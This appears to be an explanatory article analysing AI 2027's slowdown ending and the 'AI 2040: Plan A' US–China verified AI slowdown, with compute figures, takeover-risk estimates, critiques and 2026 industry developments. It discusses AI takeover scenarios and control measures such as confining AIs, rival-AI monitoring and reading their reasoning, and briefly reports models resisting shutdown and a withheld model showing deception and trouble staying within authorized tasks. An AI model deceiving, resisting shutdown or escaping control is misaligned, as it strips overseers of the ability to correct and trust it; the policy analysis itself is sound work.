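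By that standard, a plan to merge the American companies and have America slow down alone does well in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In the variant, it restores America's lead but doesn't prevent a crisis that ends in a treaty. In "Arms Race", the companies work together and America still faces a war or a nuclear standoff. Better verification looks useful in more of these stories. It makes the emergency treaty possible in the variant. In "Arms Race", America refuses a pause because it lacks better verification, and the same lack is one of the obstacles to a full halt in "Diplomacy". That is a reason to work on verification early, although the people who wrote these stories know and advise one another, so they could all be wrong about the same thing.

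## The same authors' 2026 scenario built on a US–China agreement

AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, published the scenario *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. In it, the group says it expects the winner of a real race to have little lead, and doesn't expect the winner to slow down alone to reduce the danger. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* needs both a lead and a winner willing to slow down alone, at least until OpenBrain gets its American rivals' chips. A company with no lead falls behind as soon as it pauses, and if it won't pause voluntarily, the government has to force it to.

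In the 80,000 Hours interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo also says that aligning an AI would obviously take longer than OpenBrain's three-month timetable, and probably more than a year. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi compares the slowdown ending to a "hail mary pass" and says the writers make things turn out well to show that it's possible in theory.

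However, expecting a small lead also strengthens the case for a joint slowdown under a treaty, as the new scenario proposes, even though it weakens the case for a unilateral one. In the earlier example, evenly matched countries preferred an equal treaty whatever the risk of an AI takeover.

The scenario's full title is *AI 2040: Plan A*. Larsen led the project, and his co-authors are Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dean, Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. They present the plan as a recommendation and only its consequences as predictions. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes wise choices because the story requires it, but other countries have to behave believably and cheat when they have a reason to. The scenario therefore tests China's incentives more seriously than America's.

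### Ten years instead of one

In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in about 2030 without a deal. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, describes the alternative. AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election. In 2029 the new President proposes that the two countries stop racing, and China accepts.

The first measures are crude but easy to check. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips, worth about $100 million, declare them publicly, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. Within a year, the two governments have accounted for the chips of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100s. They can't trace about 1% of sales. Analysts find half of the missing chips by spotting data centers in satellite images, and the governments offer money and legal amnesty to anyone who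 reports the rest. Meanwhile, all new training stops, though existing models can still serve customers. Each country installs devices in the other's data centers to check for hidden training runs.

By the end of 2029 most of the world has joined the agreement, and in 2030 training resumes under new rules. Developers have to publish almost all their research, though customers' conversations stay private. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Regulators steer progress toward larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because they can shut down a data center but can't take back a leaked algorithm.

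The permitted level of AI ability rises until 2035, when AIs match the top human experts in every field. Progress then pauses while vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Because people don't assume the AIs are trustworthy, they keep them in data centers that are hard to escape from, have AIs from rival companies and countries watch them, and read their written reasoning. In 2040 regulators begin to allow a careful move to superintelligence, though the pause could have continued if alignment had still been unsolved. In AI 2027, by contrast, the treaties come after superintelligence and don't restrict its development.

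### What each side gets

According to Astral Codex Ten, China agrees because it shares America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. China gains access to American algorithms and much more compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by researcher Tom Davidson, gives the compute shares before the deal and in 2040.

| | Share of world compute before the deal | Share in 2040 under Plan A |
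| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 45% |

These concessions also make China less likely to gamble on technology it barely understands, because it can catch up without doing so. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the trailing country does take that gamble.

In the scenario, America gives up most of its relative advantage but gets more time to make its own AIs safe, visibility into Chinese research, and a lower risk that a frightened rival starts a war. It also becomes far richer, because the AIs of the 2030s are powerful enough to transform the economy even without superintelligence. Output grows by about 50% in 2032, and each American adult gets a dividend that rises from $45,000 that year to about $1 million in 2035. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts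 that a single year of 50% growth is realistic. If he's right, the governments would have much less to offer people who dislike the deal, although the risk of takeover would still be a reason to support it.

Publishing research also makes a small lead less valuable, because a company can't keep its discoveries to itself. But publication could speed up the algorithmic progress that the plan is meant to restrain. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader argued that most AI progress so far, including the design behind today's language models, came from researchers giving away their ideas. Another participant reported that Dean had accepted part of this point on a podcast, saying that regulation would have to account for most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

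The last part of the bargain is "mutually assured compute destruction", named after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. America builds its new data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China builds its own in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If either country breaks the agreement, the other can switch off or destroy the cheater's machines. Kokotajlo says the purpose is to return everyone to roughly the situation before the deal, because a race that restarted with ten or a hundred times as much compute would be much faster.

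### Does cheating pay?

A secret project can win only if it stays hidden and progresses fast enough. AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% in this scenario and concludes that a secret project wouldn't be worth trying.

The estimate depends mainly on compute. In the branch where China tries it, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, estimates that ten times less compute would make the rapid growth of AI abilities about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same rule holds over larger differences, a project with a hundredth of a leading developer's compute would need about 36 years to do what the leader could do in one, or between 12 and 64 years across Larsen's range. A real project could be faster,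 since it could read everyone else's published research. Astral Codex Ten reports a similar result from the group's own calculations, in which inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips and a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Larsen says members of the team had different intuitions about secret projects and are still quite uncertain. One reason is that a secret project could steal a finished model instead of developing its own. In the scenario, the countries become confident by January 2030 that they can prevent this. If they weren't confident, they could stay paused, but they would eventually have to agree on whether prevention was possible.

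A low chance of success doesn't deter cheating unless failure would leave the cheater worse off. Suppose, as before, that a safe victory is worth 1 to China and an equal treaty 0.65. If China could cheat, get caught and keep the treaty anyway, a 10% chance of victory would make cheating worth 0.685. China is deterred only if it expects the outcome of a failed attempt to be worth less than about 0.61. Fear of misalignment is a stronger deterrent. If Chinese leaders thought an AI built in secret had a 70% chance of taking over, even a successful project would be worth only 0.3 to them, and they would have no reason to try it.

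Another objection, from a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, is that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing the agreement and running a secret project even if the project failed. But China would get the American slowdown just by signing, which is a good reason to join. Cheating would add a small chance of victory and risk ending the slowdown. The objection is more worrying if China plans to stay only until it has caught up, because then it might not mind much if the agreement collapsed.

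### Dry tinder

Forethought compares Plan A to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood, because compute accumulates while the agreement holds and would speed up any later burst of progress from AIs improving AI. World compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes that burst about five times faster, it would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who broke the agreement could also start using public algorithms that regulators had banned.

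How much this matters depends on how dangerous the original race was. Davidson points out that if the race was 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster couldn't do much more harm. If the risk was 10% and a shortage of compute would have kept progress gradual, an agreement that later collapsed could leave the world much worse off than no agreement.

The threat to destroy compute is meant to prevent such a collapse, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. They would have to detect a violation and respond almost immediately, because a delay of even a few days could let the cheater win. They would also need to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. That would wipe out most of the physical economy in both countries. Fear of retaliation, which discouraged each side from attacking first during the Cold War, could discourage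 a country from punishing a cheater under Plan A.

China would have another reason to hesitate. Both countries keep some chips in reserve that this threat can't reach, in proportion to what they had before the deal. If America cheated and the two countries then destroyed each other's data centers, China would go from about half as much compute as America to a tenth as much. America would likewise gain relative to China by punishing a Chinese violation, so its threat is more believable than China's.

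Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AIs to destroy the data centers automatically. That might make the threat believable, but it would require trust in AI that the agreement is meant to buy time to establish. He also considers freezing chip production and allowing algorithms to improve slowly. Breaking the agreement would then be less dangerous because there would be less compute to exploit. The drawbacks are that new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that large models reasoning in readable language are probably safer than small, efficient ones that don't. Davidson isn't sure which approach is better but would start by freezing chip production, because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy existing ones. He is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, and Larsen lists a version that relies on limiting compute among the alternatives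 worth writing up as scenarios.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The story also sketches what happens if the President chooses differently in 2029. The next table gives Lifland's central estimates for each plan, as Hamamoto reports them. "Takeoff" is the time from AIs that can automate coding to AIs that could take over the world. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates. Lifland says he isn't confident in the exact numbers, only that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D.

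| Plan | What America does | Takeoff | Risk of AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance the plan happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Agrees with China on a verified slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China and uses the extra time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
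| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks an indefinite worldwide halt | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Plan D leads to AI 2027's race ending. Companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety but otherwise go as fast as they can. All five authors who gave estimates consider this the most likely plan. Kokotajlo estimates a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under this plan, while Greenblatt estimates 55%.

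Plan C leads to the slowdown ending. America and China first try to negotiate, but China insists on checking compliance itself and America won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading company reluctantly pauses. Rivals catch up, and the companies soon persuade the President that they can devote 20% of their compute to safety and still stay ahead of China. Lifland estimates that using the lead to slow down adds only about a month to a one-year takeoff and lowers the risk of takeover from 75% to 60%. His co-authors' estimates of that risk under Plan C range from 20% (Greenblatt) to about 70% (Larsen and Kokotajlo).

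The slowdown ending also has a lot in common with Plan B, in which the President merges the main American developers into one project and attacks China's, much as in AI 2027. But in Plan B the rivalry escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the President must either trust the AIs or risk war. AI 2027 avoids the worst of this because China doesn't fight. The group thinks a well-executed Plan B might gain more time than Plan C, but that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

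Lifland estimates a 28% risk of takeover under Plan A, and his co-authors' estimates range from 19% to 30%. The interview published by Rodriguez and Cox gives odds of 5–20% that something like Plan A happens, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance that it ends in total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His number may be lower than the takeover estimates because a takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo soon changed his mind about how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. He and his colleagues call Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" in their announcement of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*.

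### The price in Washington

Many of the objections concern politics. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared danger doesn't settle which country keeps the lead. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but they are the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. A deal that preserved America's advantage would look like containment to Beijing. Better inspections can't help if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both governments.

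The reserve chips partly address this concern. If the agreement collapsed and both countries destroyed the compute under threat, America would recover its tenfold advantage over China. But it wouldn't recover its lead in algorithms, and China would probably have caught up in chip technology too. Davidson shares the concern because he thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably produce a global dictator, but he still thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

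Lifland's and Greenblatt's risk estimates suggest when Washington might accept a deal. On the values used earlier, America gets 1 for its own safe victory, 0.3 for China's, 0.65 for a safe tie and nothing after a takeover. If America has a 95% chance of winning and racing carries Lifland's 75% risk of takeover, racing is worth about 0.24 to America. A tie with his 28% risk is worth about 0.47. But with Greenblatt's 45% risk from racing, the race is worth about 0.53, more than the tie. Friedman's objection is therefore strong if American leaders are sure of winning and only moderately afraid of their own AI. If they had just a 50% chance of winning, racing would be worth about 0.36 even at Greenblatt's 45% risk, and they would prefer the deal.

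Friedman also questions whether either government could carry out Plan A. American developers are private companies, and Congress, the courts and the states all have a say over them. China can direct its companies more easily, but it's poorly suited to independent audits and public disclosure. Plan A requires each country to develop the other's strengths within about three years, and it relies on inspection technology that mostly isn't ready. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers and limited visits to civilian data centers. Those would be easier to agree on, but they wouldn't stop a race that was about to reach superintelligence.

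Canada and Mongolia would have to consent too, and Friedman complains that the plan treats them as convenient locations. An American commentator doubts that Canadian voters would welcome thousands of Chinese data centers if they learned that America had picked Canada because it could easily attack the data centers there. Zvi thinks getting Canada to agree wouldn't be especially hard if it made enough money from hosting them. Friedman's more serious worry is that the exposed data centers would encourage a government to strike or seize them during a false alarm, before its rival could act.

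Even if both governments agreed, the deal might not last. According to Friedman, the group's own analysis gives it about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Scott Alexander notes that the START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before they lapsed, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Because the agreement might not last, he argues that the countries should advance as fast as they safely can while it holds. The 48% estimate could also support Davidson's preference for accumulating less compute in the meantime.

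When people say that America or China would never agree to the deal, Zvi tells them to find an alternative. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that the deal is possible. Kokotajlo accepts that his audience probably won't listen, but thinks it's still worth recommending what would be good.

### Arms control with an adversary

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such agreements altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Their essay appeared four days after *AI 2040* and doesn't mention it. They expect America to obey a treaty because its courts would enforce it, and China to cheat because the Party stands above the law there. They also think China favors arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about and didn't punish, and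 Soviet violations during the Cold War. They want America to develop AI as fast as it can and deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them.

Plan A accepts much of this description of China. It includes the inspections, the foreign data centers and the threat of destruction because neither country expects the other to keep its word. The Versailles example is still troubling because the problem there was a lack of will to respond, which is also Davidson's main concern.

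Dodge and Hochberg are less convincing when they say that inspectors can't monitor AI. The same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack, but Plan A monitors chips and training runs. They describe hardware as the most visible part of the industry, and their own policy depends on tracking it. They cite smuggling cases to show how badly governments currently do this. If governments could improve enough to keep chips away from China, they would have many of the tools they need to count chips under an agreement. China would also have more reason to cooperate if it got something in return.

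Their recommendation also doesn't address the risk that America's own AI escapes control. They describe experiments in which AI models resisted shutdown, but they conclude that speed is the only plausible way to keep a technical advantage. That follows if losing to China is the main danger, but the AI Futures Project thinks racing is more likely than not to end in an AI takeover, in which case America would lose the advantage anyway.

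Kokotajlo offers a different precedent, the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two countries had been near-enemies, yet their staffs coordinated constantly, even while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project. He expects Plan A to resemble that alliance, with hundreds of officials in daily contact, more than a treaty that both sides sign and then leave alone. The analogy depends on both governments seeing AI as a common enemy. Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when the alliance formed in 1941, whereas a misaligned AI might show no hostility until it was too late.

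### The case for stopping completely

Other critics think Plan A doesn't go far enough. Nate Soares of MIRI, according to Zvi, prefers Plan S, in which America and China lead a worldwide halt. Existing models keep running, but governments ban large training runs and research into better algorithms, and progress slows at least tenfold. Soares calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects people who work on alignment with AI help to settle on wrong answers and push ahead. He thinks Plan A's best chance is to produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

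The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might even be better than its own proposal, Plan A. It prefers Plan A because it expects even a well-run halt to break down within about a decade, restarting the race. Alignment research would have made less progress by then than under Plan A, because researchers would have had no new AIs to study or to help with the work. A halt is simpler, though, so inexperienced regulators would find it harder to get wrong.

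One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion proposes destroying the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them so that a halt would last. Rebuilding them might take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to repair a broken agreement. The participant also doubts that officials could reliably slow algorithmic progress, which is much harder to notice than a missing factory. For example, an Indian company might publish a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. By the time American regulators suspected that the method also made models smarter, European and American companies would have copied it, and no President would want a diplomatic crisis over an ambiguous test result.

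An author replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make a secret project with 100,000 chips more dangerous. Under Plan A, the project would compete with legitimate developers that had far more compute, whereas after the factories were gone it might be the only serious project in the world. By 2040 it could be a few years away from automating AI research, with superintelligence probably a few years later. The participant answers that chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would be willing to bomb it. Neither claims to have settled the question.

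### Starting at home

In *AI 2040* the international agreement comes before serious regulation at home. The group later suggested, in August 2026, that America might regulate its own companies first. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now favors this and would then invite China to match the rules. He argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, because much of China's progress builds on American models and methods.

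According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research, and he suggested cutting this to something like 10%. By Larsen's rule, a fivefold cut would make rapid AI progress about 3.5 times slower. The companies could use the rest of their compute for customers and safety work, so they would lose less than in a full pause.

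This would be a unilateral slowdown, but the government would impose it on every American developer, so none would have to let a domestic rival overtake it. It could also work without a large national lead, as long as China depended on American progress. The more Chinese developers could do on their own, the more America would need China to adopt the same limits.

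## How the assumed lead and willingness to slow compare with 2026

*AI 2027* gives figures for the speed of progress, the gap between competitors and each country's compute, which together determine how much room a leader has to slow down. By December 2026, twenty months after publication, most of these figures can be compared with evidence, and there have been some real decisions about whether to hold back.

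### Grading the forecast

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each one, it estimates how fast the quantity moved relative to the prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted a valuation of $500 billion by June, but OpenAI reached that figure in October. Growth that was predicted to take about two months took about six, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

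They then combined the predictions by category and got 58–66%, depending on how they averaged. In February, they summarized this as about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but they consider that a worse indicator. In July, with more data, their preliminary figure rose to about 75%.

These averages cover very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the story predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Compute grew mostly on schedule, although Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that nobody had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. The length of coding task that an AI can complete with 80% reliability grew at 104% of the predicted pace, or 66% when compared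 with the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

At 65% of the story's speed, going from automated coding to superintelligence would take about a year and a half instead of a year, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved that date to mid-2030.

Stretching the whole story like this wouldn't give OpenBrain much more room to slow down. Its lead would grow from two months to three, but if alignment research slowed in proportion, the work it has to fit into that lead would grow from three months to more than four and a half. The extra time would mainly help with things people do at human speed, such as negotiating a treaty or installing inspection equipment.

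### The forecast speeds up again

During 2026 the group's forecasts moved back toward the story's timeline. In April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August changed little. It gave the forecast of Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, as a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. A company would do better with such an AI and no human researchers than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

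On 5 November METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of Anthropic. It had spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing employees, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. It also guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI doing AI research. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

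This speedup was much larger than the group had expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of one this large by November. They calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of AI 2027. The rough formula from the start of the story suggests that actual progress is close to the scenario's schedule. It converts overall progress at 1.7 times the normal rate to algorithmic progress at about 2.4 times the normal rate, which OpenBrain reaches around the end of 2026.

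All of the update's authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In the story it arrives in August 2027. They put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate.

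This agreement is limited evidence because most of these methods rely on the same recent acceleration at one company. METR's range for the increase is 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about question difficulty. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, unlike much research. METR also concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the change is in the right direction but still puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

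The February and November results are compatible. The grading measures how far a range of quantities had progressed since early 2025, whereas the update is about how much AI is now speeding up research. Real AI progress could have been behind the scenario at first and now be catching up.

Whether it does depends largely on how much AI can speed up its own development, which Kokotajlo debated with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in late November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil describes a feedback loop in which better AIs find better algorithms, which produce still better AIs, without more chips or real-world data. If the loop is strong enough, it might deliver ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence so far doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo puts it above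 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to automate AI research fully in 2027, and that AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

Their disagreement greatly affects how much a lead is worth. In AI 2027, a two-month lead is worth years of ordinary research because the loop is strong. If Erdil is right, it is probably worth only two months, and a leader could pause for a few weeks without giving a rival a decisive advantage.

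### How far behind is China?

In AI 2027, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027, after China steals Agent-2. Estimates of the real gap depend on the models compared and the method used to convert scores into time.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, he looks for the first public proprietary model that scored at least as high. The leading open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, which combines many benchmarks.

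| Comparison | Period | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro against the best public models (Raschka) | 4 November 2026, when Moonshot released the weights | 64 days |
| The same model (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best open-weight against best closed models (Epoch AI) | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Chinese against American models (Epoch AI) | Average since 2023 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

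Kimi's gap grew by 29 days in 29 days only because Moonshot hadn't released anything better, so a gap measured on a single date can be misleading, especially just after a release. Raschka's method probably also slightly understates the gap. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in steps, so there is rarely an American model with exactly the same score as a Chinese one. The first American model to exceed that score may have come out some time after American developers could have matched it.

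Conversions from scores to months are even less stable. The open-weight gap has averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index since January. Epoch AI measured the frontier's trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. But Epoch AI puts the actual lag at four months, because the leading models have recently been improving faster than that trend. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported "near parity", citing a 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford University's AI Index. That is a difference in scores, so it can't be compared with a two-month lead.

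The story's assumption about China therefore looks reasonable, though it may slightly overstate the American lead. Measured by public models, a Chinese developer is already about as close as DeepCent gets with a stolen model. The main reason for doubt is that the story compares the companies' best internal models, while these figures cover public ones. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would withhold its model Claude Mythos because of its cyberattack capabilities. It released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, on 9 June (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). A ranking of public models could therefore have missed about two months of American progress. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

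Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could also widen to nine months because of export controls, China's still-developing chips and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers).

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that, for a slowdown, today's gap matters less than what would happen to it afterwards. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from America through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and using American models in their research.

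Suppose America is three months ahead and halves its speed, while China would otherwise keep to America's original pace. If China's progress doesn't depend on America's, China catches up in six months. If half of China's progress depends on America's and slows with it, catching up takes a year. These shares are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows how cutting off distillation could give American companies more time without a larger initial lead.

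Theft could reduce the American lead. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and possibly the weights. The theft in AI 2027 happens two models earlier, but it reduces the lead in the same way.

### The gap at home

The story is less accurate about OpenBrain's American competitors. It puts them three to nine months behind OpenBrain in late 2025 and keeps them there for most of 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi scored 55, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On this measure, neither OpenAI nor Google had a public model better than Kimi, China's best.

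Companies with equal scores may not be equally good at automating research, but there is no sign that any of them could, like OpenBrain, pause for three months and worry only about China. A company that paused alone would probably be overtaken by a domestic rival within weeks. The later story in which two American companies are a month behind OpenBrain is closer to the real situation.

China's developers are even more divided. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns near the front. In AI 2027, China has by now begun to nationalize AI research, and one collective uses almost half the country's compute. A treaty with the real China would have to cover many more developers, but none of them could put the whole country's chips into a single training run, as DeepCent can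 in the scenario.

### Compute

AI 2027 gives American companies 70% of the world's AI compute in August 2027 and China 10%, a ratio of seven to one. The AI Futures Project estimated the 2024 shares, based on advanced AI chips, at 75% and 15%, or five to one. The scenario therefore assumes that America's relative advantage grows after 2024, but the 2024 estimate can't show whether it has.

News from late 2026 mostly points in that direction. Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, had stopped selling them to China, and in November it also stopped shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its rules on overseas data centers. But AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of press reports, cites a Bloomberg investigation that found some of Nvidia's most powerful chips in at least two data centers in China, although Washington had never approved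 them for export there. Smuggling on this scale could make China's share larger than official sales suggest, but still far smaller than America's.

The national ratio is also a poor guide to how much one company could spare. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute before the President transfers its rivals' chips to it. With three American companies level, it isn't obvious which one a real President would choose, and the other two would have much more to lose than OpenBrain's trailing competitors.

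### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, a decision that resembles the vote against Agent-4. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

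OpenAI gave up a product launch without a rival doing the same. This is some evidence against the bleakest models of a race, in which closely matched competitors take almost no precautions. But the delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

A company can delay a release while continuing development. In the story, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public and uses it to triple the speed of its research, and the slowdown ending begins only when the company stops relying on Agent-4 internally. OpenAI chose on its own to hold back a product, but that would count as a unilateral slowdown in the story's sense only if it had also stopped using its best models to build better ones.

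### Can the companies slow down together?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. According to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader could gain from a slowdown that keeps competitors in their current order, but it also has the most to lose if it slows down alone, which may be why Amodei wants rules for everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps by Anthropic.

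On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

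Such an agreement needs a measure that competitors can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is simple to calculate and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which abilities are dangerous.

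Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by being rewarded for succeeding at tasks. A company could then stay under the limit while its AI became much better at research. This is a serious flaw in a limit meant to prevent a race like OpenBrain's, where AI research is the most important ability.

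The exchange is the closest the companies have come to mutual restraint, but it is still a proposal, and neither has accepted a limit. METR's figures suggest that Anthropic's models were still improving at almost twice their old rate this autumn. An agreement between American companies would also leave out Moonshot and the other Chinese developers. Publishing comparable figures is still useful, because a company is more likely to slow down if it can see whether its rivals are slowing too.

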